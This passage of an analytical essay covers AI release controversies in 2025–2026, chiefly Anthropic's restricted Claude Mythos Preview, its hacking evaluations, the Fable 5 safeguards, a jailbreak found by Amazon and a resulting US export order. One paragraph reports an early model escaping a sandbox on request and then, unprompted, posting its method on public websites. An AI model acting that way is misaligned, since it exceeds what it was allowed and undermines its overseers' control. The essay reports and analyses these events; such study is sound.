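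The fault got plenty of attention. Willison (2025) called it "a big story" and had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. He found OpenAI's first statement thin. The rollback was popular. Users got back a version they had been using days earlier, so they lost nothing they valued, and no rival had time to gain from the interruption. The Marketing AI Institute praised OpenAI's unusual openness and quoted a commentator, Roetzer, who noted that a developer could not have rolled back a model whose weights were public.

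OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely, and to consider trials with volunteers before some releases. Concern about vulnerable users continued after the rollback. A later *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*. The article suggests that OpenAI was right to treat flattery as more than an annoyance, though it does not show that the four-day update harmed these people.

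### An open-weight model delayed twice

Roetzer's point applied to OpenAI's next delay, which affected its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The model missed its first release date, in June 2025, and Altman said this was because researchers had found something that would be worth the wait. On 12 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again, writing that OpenAI needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. He added that nobody can take weights back once they are out.

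Developers who had been waiting were disappointed, but there was little anger. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* supported the delay, and 75% of respondents to its poll said AI companies should delay launches for safety. Another 10% would accept a delay only if there was a real risk, and 10% thought delays hurt progress. The respondents were self-selected readers of a phone website, so they do not represent the public, let alone the programmers who wanted the model. The timing also helped OpenAI, because that same week Musk's chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The article cited Grok as an example of what more testing might prevent.

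OpenAI did lose some ground to competitors. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had published the weights of its large model Kimi K2 the day before Altman's announcement, and other Chinese developers released strong open models before the end of July. A sceptic could suspect that OpenAI wanted time to improve a model that Kimi K2 might have overshadowed, because the June delay had been about quality and outsiders could not see what the company did with the extra weeks in July.

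OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August, about three weeks after the second date it had missed. It reported that it had retrained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cyberattacks, and that even these stayed below the "high" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. This was the right test for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it in the same way. OpenAI found no danger serious enough to stop the release, but the check was still worth a three-week delay because the company could not reverse the release afterward.

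### Why Gemini was loud

OpenAI's pre-release precautions with Voice Engine and its open-weight model drew less attention than either of the faults that users found themselves. People could share a picture of a Black Viking or a ridiculous compliment in seconds, but they had nothing similar to share from a voice model they could not use or weights that had not been released.

Precaution cannot fully explain the quieter response to these delays, because GPT-2 was also withheld as a precaution and caused an uproar. In 2019 researchers expected laboratories to publish their models, and OpenAI's refusal broke a custom that benefited them. By 2024 OpenAI had been selling access to closed models for almost four years, and few people probably expected it to give Voice Engine away. OpenAI was still promising to publish the open-weight model, and did so within weeks. Altman said only that OpenAI had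 not finished checking that model, not that it was dangerous, so critics had no frightening claim to mock.

Gemini and GPT-4o both had obvious faults, but only Gemini's became a national political dispute. Its pictures fed into an existing quarrel about race and diversity in an election year, while GPT-4o's flattery offended neither party. OpenAI also replaced its faulty update within days, while Google took half a year. The speed may matter less than the politics, since most of the outcry over Gemini came in the first week, before anyone knew how long the pause would last.

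Meta's image generator, Imagine, made much the same mistake. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* notes that critics found that it also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers. This never became a scandal on the same scale, even though Meta was not a popular company. Google's error came to light first, and most people rely on Google to look things up, much as Meta had advertised Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge before its errors emerged.

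The amount of complaint was a poor measure of danger in these cases. Gemini's pictures were insulting and historically false, but few viewers can have believed them. A chatbot that praises a user for starving, or a convincing copy of a relative's voice on the telephone, could do someone much more harm, yet neither caused OpenAI nearly as much trouble as Google had over its pictures of Vikings.

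## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a model offered only to selected organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. There had been little fuss when OpenAI withheld Voice Engine two years earlier, but this announcement alarmed banks, regulators and newspaper columnists within days. Critics repeated most of the complaints they had made about GPT-2.

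Anthropic had built a general-purpose model, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributed the danger to general improvements rather than special training in security. A model that reads and writes code well can also find mistakes in it. Security specialists call a mistake that an attacker could use a *vulnerability*, and a working method of using it an *exploit*.

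*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, said that AI models were better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

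### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) that it restricted the model largely because of its hacking skills, which help defenders repair software and attackers break into it. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Under that policy, it had assessed the model for help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned behaviour and for the automation of AI research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Because hacking was not one of these categories, Anthropic could rate catastrophic risk as low while warning that the fallout from such skills "could be severe", and outsiders had no threshold, set in advance, against which to check the decision.

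Some of the model's own behaviour had also worried Anthropic's staff. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher got an unexpected email while in a park. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic considered the final version its best-behaved model so far, but thought it probably carried the greatest risk of this kind, because people would give it harder work and watch it less closely. These concerns were not the main reason for limiting access, and Anthropic had been using early versions widely inside the company since 24 February.

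### Who got access, and at what price

Anthropic offered restricted access through Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; Apple; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software that many others rely on.

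Anthropic monitored the partners' requests for misuse but did not block any, because a filter that stops attackers also hinders people testing their own defences. It relied instead on having chosen its partners well. For a future public model, it planned to block prohibited uses and many requests that could help either attackers or defenders.

Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so a scan that took in 10 million tokens of code and produced 1 million tokens of analysis would cost $375. Participants could also reach the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three partners that were selling access to the model as well as using it. AWS published *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos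 Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) on the day of the announcement.

### The objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Somebody has to check every alarm, and a low error rate can still produce a great many false ones, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text. Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate or compared the model with existing security tools. According to the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she also said that Anthropic could present not releasing the model as a public service when it really stopped experts from checking its claims. That was not wholly fair, because Anthropic had given the model to government testers and to two independent groups, METR and Epoch AI, although it had chosen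 all of them itself.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* examined the claim that the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in about 90% of them. Anthropic had extrapolated from those to the unreviewed reports.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thought the progress was real but gradual. *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* pointed out that Anthropic had credited its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 such flaws, some of them decades old. On one well-known security test, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, which Newport called solid incremental progress.

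One could also say that the failures had halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Other tests showed a much larger gap. When Anthropic tested whether the models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, a figure that the security expert Bruce Schneier repeated in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Researchers had a similar argument over GPT-2, whose lead was small on one measure and very large on another. Anthropic said it feared that people would use the model to attack software, so the Firefox result seems more relevant here.

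In *Three reasons to think the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Gary Marcus noted that Anthropic had run that test without the browser's "sandbox", a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would also have had to get past it. Marcus thought the model was only incrementally better than other recent ones, and wrote that he felt "we were played".

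Marcus's political objection did not depend on the size of the danger. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he credited Anthropic with "some admirable restraint" but doubted its competitors would show as much. Without government control over releases, he wrote, the public was "entirely at the mercy of individual CEOs". He wanted an international agency and a treaty. A friend who had read his draft added that outsiders could not tell real concern from fear used as marketing, and saw this as another reason for government oversight.

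Sam Altman made the best-known accusation of hype on a podcast, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. He called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, threatens to drop it on people and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in the industry cite safety to keep AI in the hands of a small group, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026).

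Altman was wrong about who was paying the $100 million. Anthropic was giving it away in credits, though it planned to charge afterwards. He was also a competitor, and his own company had withheld GPT-2 and would delay a model that August over its hacking skills. His second point was harder to dismiss, because Anthropic alone had decided which companies would get a head start in fixing their software.

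Other critics saw the announcement as part of a pattern across the industry. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argued that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute claimed that such talk helps hold off regulators. Here it seems to have had the opposite effect, at least at first, because financial regulators took an immediate interest and Marcus used the episode to argue for stricter law.

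### What outside testers measured

The UK AI Security Institute had tested the model before the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. Each task involves breaking into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so the institute had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely. The institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

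The simulated networks had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given a way in, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, he called the model "a big deal" but said it was unlikely to end the world. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said a large fraction of cybersecurity professors considered it "pretty much what was expected".

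In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three of ten.

Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), assessing the model's ability to exploit flaws separately from its ability to find them. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. This gives some support to both Newport and Anthropic, because seven months is a large jump for a single model but also implies that ordinary progress would have brought the same ability by about November.

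Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was an advance in finding flaws. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones if somebody had spent as much running them.

Critics gave much weight to an experiment by AISLE, a security start-up, in which small open-weight models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. Newport mistakenly cited the experiment twice. A reader pointed out under his article that a remark by the head of Hugging Face, which Newport had presented as separate confirmation, referred to the same experiment. The reader also quoted AISLE's own account of the experiment's limits. The company had shown each model the faulty piece of code directly,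 often with a hint about what to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had started from entire programs. AISLE argued that a well-designed system can narrow down the search for a small model, but the experiment did not test that step. It shows that small models can understand such flaws, but is much weaker evidence that they could have found them.

The sceptics have better evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already examined their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. However, curl is a single, unusually well-checked program, so Mythos Preview may still find many flaws in other software.

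### Flaws found and flaws repaired

On 22 May Anthropic answered part of Khlaaf's complaint in its update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Together, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 flaws of all kinds and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cisco's security chief said in The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) that the model also helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. The partners had received free credits and had reason to speak well of the model, but anyone can inspect Mozilla's changes to Firefox.

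Anthropic had meanwhile used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms checked a sample of what it rated as serious.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Real and serious, among those checked | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
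| Repaired | 75 |

Most of the reports were therefore valid, but more than a third of those checked were false or described problems less serious than the model had estimated. The 90% agreement on severity among the first 198 reports had overstated the model's accuracy.

Repairs were slow because volunteers maintain much of this software. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Schneier called the scheme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models did, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic had a fair reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but this kept anyone from checking most of its count.

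Some of the details came out in late summer, when Anthropic updated its public list. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic now claimed 26,153 findings of all severities but had entered only 2,736 in the list. Of these, maintainers had repaired 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Anthropic's summary gave 421 repairs, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

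The 245 withdrawals are 9% of the list, which roughly fits Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings were real, although maintainers may yet reject some of the 2,096 reports still open. Garrity thought the number of withdrawals cast doubt on that claim, but his figures on severity are more damaging. Anthropic had justified its caution by the number of serious flaws, and the people who knew the software best thought many of those flaws were not serious.

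### The comparison with GPT-2

Critics treated GPT-2, announced seven years earlier, as the obvious precedent. When Anthropic put a version of Mythos with safeguards on general sale on 9 June, Marcus wrote that people now at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and had used the same strategy ever since: "Scare, hype, release."

Both announcements described a worrying ability and gave striking examples, and both developers kept the model from most of the people who wanted to check the claims. Newspapers summarised both as "too dangerous to release". But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had better safeguards, so the June release did not in itself contradict its earlier position. Marcus's criticism of the timing is stronger. On 22 May, 18 days before the release, Anthropic had written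 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, rejected the comparison with GPT-2. He argued that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution because it did not know what large amounts of machine-written text would do, whereas Anthropic could name the harm. Anyone with a credit card, he said, could have used Mythos Preview to attack nearly all the world's important software. He probably overstated how easy that would have been, given the limits of the British tests, but the distinction is sound. OpenAI had found no actual misuse in 2019 and could not identify a likely victim. By contrast, software makers in 2026 were confirming and repairing flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and a government body had watched it take over a badly defended network.

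Mowshowitz and Scientific American treated Mythos Preview as the first model since GPT-2 that a major developer had kept from the public. They overlooked Google's Meena and Imagen, Anthropic's first Claude, and Voice Engine. GPT-2 is a tempting precedent because it was famous and turned out to be harmless. Imagen is a less reassuring one because a rival soon published a similar model, which people used to make sexual images of others without their consent.

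### How soon rivals caught up

Anthropic's head start was short. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that the AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put GPT-5.5's success rate on the expert tasks at 71.4%, about the same as Mythos Preview's. By comparison, a public model took six months to match GPT-2.

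Sceptics reasoned that if GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos Preview and its release caused no disaster, Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found that some of the early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that both models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests, which hid the difference between them. On newer, harder tests of exploiting flaws, the version that the partners received was clearly ahead. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend, compared with seven for Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos Preview also did better in the institute's own retest in May, finishing the company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5.

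The harmless release of GPT-5.5 is reassuring about a model somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. It also shows how little time a developer can gain by withholding a model, especially when the dangerous skill comes from progress that every competitor is making. Anthropic made a similar point in April, when it said it was hurrying to help defenders because these abilities would probably spread.

### Those left out

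All eleven named partners are American. Companies and officials elsewhere heard that the model had found serious flaws in software they used, but they could not run it themselves. Nine days after the announcement, Scientific American reported that German banks were consulting the authorities and security experts about the risk, and that the Bank of England had stepped up its testing for AI risks. Martin said that organisations rarely lose money "by predicting calamity". According to Swire, security chiefs and the firms that sell to them have a rational incentive to stress the worst case, so their alarm did not independently confirm the danger.

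Britain was better placed than most countries because its institute had tested the model. Anthropic later extended the scheme to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Most countries were still excluded.

Organisations without access benefited indirectly when Apple, Microsoft or an open-source project repaired a flaw in software they used. But nobody at Anthropic or its partners was examining the software that a German bank or a hospital had written for itself. These organisations could use weaker public models, and many did. Anthropic reported that customers of its ordinary security product, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, had repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than volunteers had repaired in the open-source projects. The companies were repairing their own code with their own staff, which may have mattered more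 than which model they used. The Star's analysis likewise quotes an unnamed source who thought that most organisations' bigger problem was coping with the large number of findings.

Independent security researchers had fewer alternatives. They needed a strong model to check Anthropic's claims and to do their ordinary work, which often looks like an attack. Anthropic let some of them apply to use its public models with fewer restrictions. It did not open a programme to any security professional who qualified until 6 October. That programme had three levels of access and included newer Mythos models.

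### What Anthropic gave up and what it gained

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale for 63 days before releasing the public version. The essay *Against credulous AI hype* quotes a report that Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from current sales, had risen from $9 billion in December to $30 billion by early April. At the April rate, Anthropic would sell about $5.2 billion worth of services in 63 days. If a general release had raised sales by a tenth, which is only a guess, the delay cost Anthropic about $520 million in revenue. The free credits add less than their face value of $100 million to that cost, because companies normally charge more for computing than they spend to provide it.

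These sums look large enough to deter a company that was only pretending, but Anthropic's actual loss may have been smaller. It was charging for restricted access, or soon would be, which would recover part of the loss. Its sales had more than tripled in a few months, so it may also have been short of chips. If it could not have served Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it gave up much less by waiting. It has not published the figures that would settle this.

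The decision brought Anthropic valuable publicity. *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called it a "terrifying warning sign", and some of the world's largest companies had publicly backed the project. Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's valuation then rose sharply. But investors had also just learned how fast its revenue was growing, which would have raised the valuation even without Mythos.

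Anthropic also had something to gain in Washington, where it was in open conflict with the federal government. A company that holds a tool of obvious military value, and has shown it can be trusted with it, is harder for the government to shut out. Anthropic announced that it was discussing the model's abilities with officials and offered to help judge the risks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, praised the company's handling of the model, and Ingram quotes him in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* as wishing that the government "were not trying to destroy Anthropic".

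By the costly-signals reasoning, an insincere company might have made the same choice, since it would have valued the publicity and goodwill just as much. The decision is better evidence of sincerity than the withholding of Voice Engine, because Anthropic had more sales to lose, but weaker evidence than the delay of the first Claude, because Anthropic did not advertise that delay. Outsiders had less need to settle the motive than they did with GPT-2 in February 2019, because they could look at Mozilla's repairs and the British tests, and nothing comparable had existed for GPT-2.

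## Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026: hidden limits and a government order

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model in two versions. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and offered Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to vetted partners from Project Glasswing. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was less than half the price of Mythos Preview, as Anthropic pointed out, but twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-best public model.

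Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked each conversation. If a user asked about certain subjects in hacking, biology or chemistry, or tried to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a classifier stopped Fable 5 from replying. Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the boundary would still be far from anything dangerous. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported early data showing that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

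### Why release it in June?

In May Anthropic still considered every company's safeguards, including its own, too weak for such models. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it now felt "more confident with our safety guardrails". In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. American and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

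The timing also suggested a commercial motive. Anthropic had filed to go public eight days earlier, and The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* described the launch as coming "days before a potential record IPO". A company about to sell shares would like investors to see its best product on sale. The extra safety staff do not rule this out, since a company in a hurry to sell would also have hurried its safeguards. But Anthropic did accept some commercial losses by blocking harmless requests from paying customers. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, a policy some of them disliked.

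### Weaker answers without notice

The first backlash began within hours, over a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card. Anthropic wrote that it would secretly worsen Fable 5's answers when users asked for help building leading AI models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train models. It might alter the request, adjust the model's internal activity with *steering vectors*, or slightly change the model's weights. Anthropic said it was limiting this help because recent models could speed up AI development. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

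*Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had praised Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, called this "shockingly hostile". He also thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several others. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who had treated both sides of the GPT-2 dispute with some sympathy, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

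Anthropic apologised the next day and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". From that week, Fable 5 would openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8, and software using the model through the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

The secrecy did more damage than an open refusal would have, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 a thousand questions about training code. The model gets 50 wrong through its own mistakes, and the safeguard spoils another 10. If Anthropic marks those 10, the researcher can take them to another model and judge Fable 5 on the rest. Otherwise, the researcher has 60 bad answers and cannot tell which are deliberate. A second researcher, whose questions never trigger the safeguard, has 50 bad answers and just as much reason to be suspicious. The share of traffic affected therefore understates how many people lose confidence in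 the model.

Deliberately bad code can also lead someone to abandon a good idea, while a refusal only delays them. Outsiders can count open refusals and complain about the mistaken ones, but they cannot audit restrictions they cannot detect.

Secrecy had a purpose, because someone trying to evade a safeguard would learn from a notice that they needed to reword the request. Anthropic said it was most concerned about the people most willing to break its terms. It had also disclosed the policy, which is how critics found it. But from that disclosure customers could learn only that some answers might be deliberately poor, not which ones.

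Making the limits visible did not answer Howard's objection. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, so the safeguard protected its business as well as slowing AI development. The Batch compared this to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rivals to its applications. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) wanted the company to drop these refusals altogether. Anthropic kept them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company gave a further reason, that foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their own AI chips.

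### The order of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials that his company's researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon who say that Jassy mentioned the finding on a call about something else. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who says that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

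At about 1 p.m. on the Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Dario Amodei argued over three calls that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the rule also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers, and it later explained that it could not reliably check their nationality in real time. Willison (2026), who had a program sending Fable 5 a greeting every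 minute, got the last reply just before 9:58 p.m. Washington time.

The order was legally novel. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology is transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Lutnick also relied on rules against supplying the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but applied them to all foreigners worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

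Fable 5 was withdrawn on security grounds, but Anthropic wanted to keep selling it. The withdrawal therefore does not count as restraint by the company, and the lost sales are not evidence of how much it was willing to give up for safety. The two sides disagree about how firmly Anthropic resisted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Fable 5 was still online nearly three hours after the deadline. Anthropic's decision not to comply at once is weak evidence that it was unwilling to give up sales for safety, because it may sincerely have thought the request mistaken.

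### Was the danger real?

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing that needed a Mythos-class model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match what the researchers got from Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She is an experienced outsider, though Anthropic chose to show her the report.

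According to Cai and Haslett, the officials had passed Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and believed they had "proof". Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, and the officials' later explanations were general. Sacks argued that a bypass had to be serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon. He was assuming that the bypass gave access to the model's full hacking skills, which Anthropic denied.

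Anthropic has the better published evidence about this bypass, but its tests are less reassuring about future ones. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, so only the safeguards kept Mythos 5's skills from the public, and someone had found a gap within two days. Anthropic thought people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and it relied on making them hard to discover and on catching misuse quickly. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can provide.

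### Whether Anthropic's warnings contributed

Officials repeatedly judged Fable 5 by what Anthropic had said about Mythos. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). One official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Anthropic had made much the same argument in April for giving defenders a head start.

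The warnings had also changed policy before June. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the heads of important banks in April to discuss the risks from Mythos. He then steered the administration away from a hands-off approach, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. Amodei made his case to Bessent on 12 June but did not persuade him.

Still, officials made most of these statements after the order, when they needed to justify it, and quoting Anthropic's own warnings was an easy way to do that. In October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". The government also had other grievances. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5's launch. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a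 South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the order.

Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over its refusal to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. But Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company, according to Fortune (2026).

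On the officials' own account, the warnings probably contributed to the order, but Anthropic's reassurances also mattered. Anthropic had told the government that the underlying model was dangerous and that the safeguards would contain it, so even a narrow gap in them looked like a broken assurance. The order makes it a little less plausible that future warnings are hype, because a developer that exaggerates its product's danger for publicity now has to consider that a government may believe it and take the product off the market.

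### The agreement and the return

The restrictions came off in two steps.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list, more than 100 of them |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

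In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic and the listed organisations to let their foreign employees use Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

In return, Anthropic promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they could test both before release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One factor would be how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, the point on which Anthropic and the government had disagreed in June.

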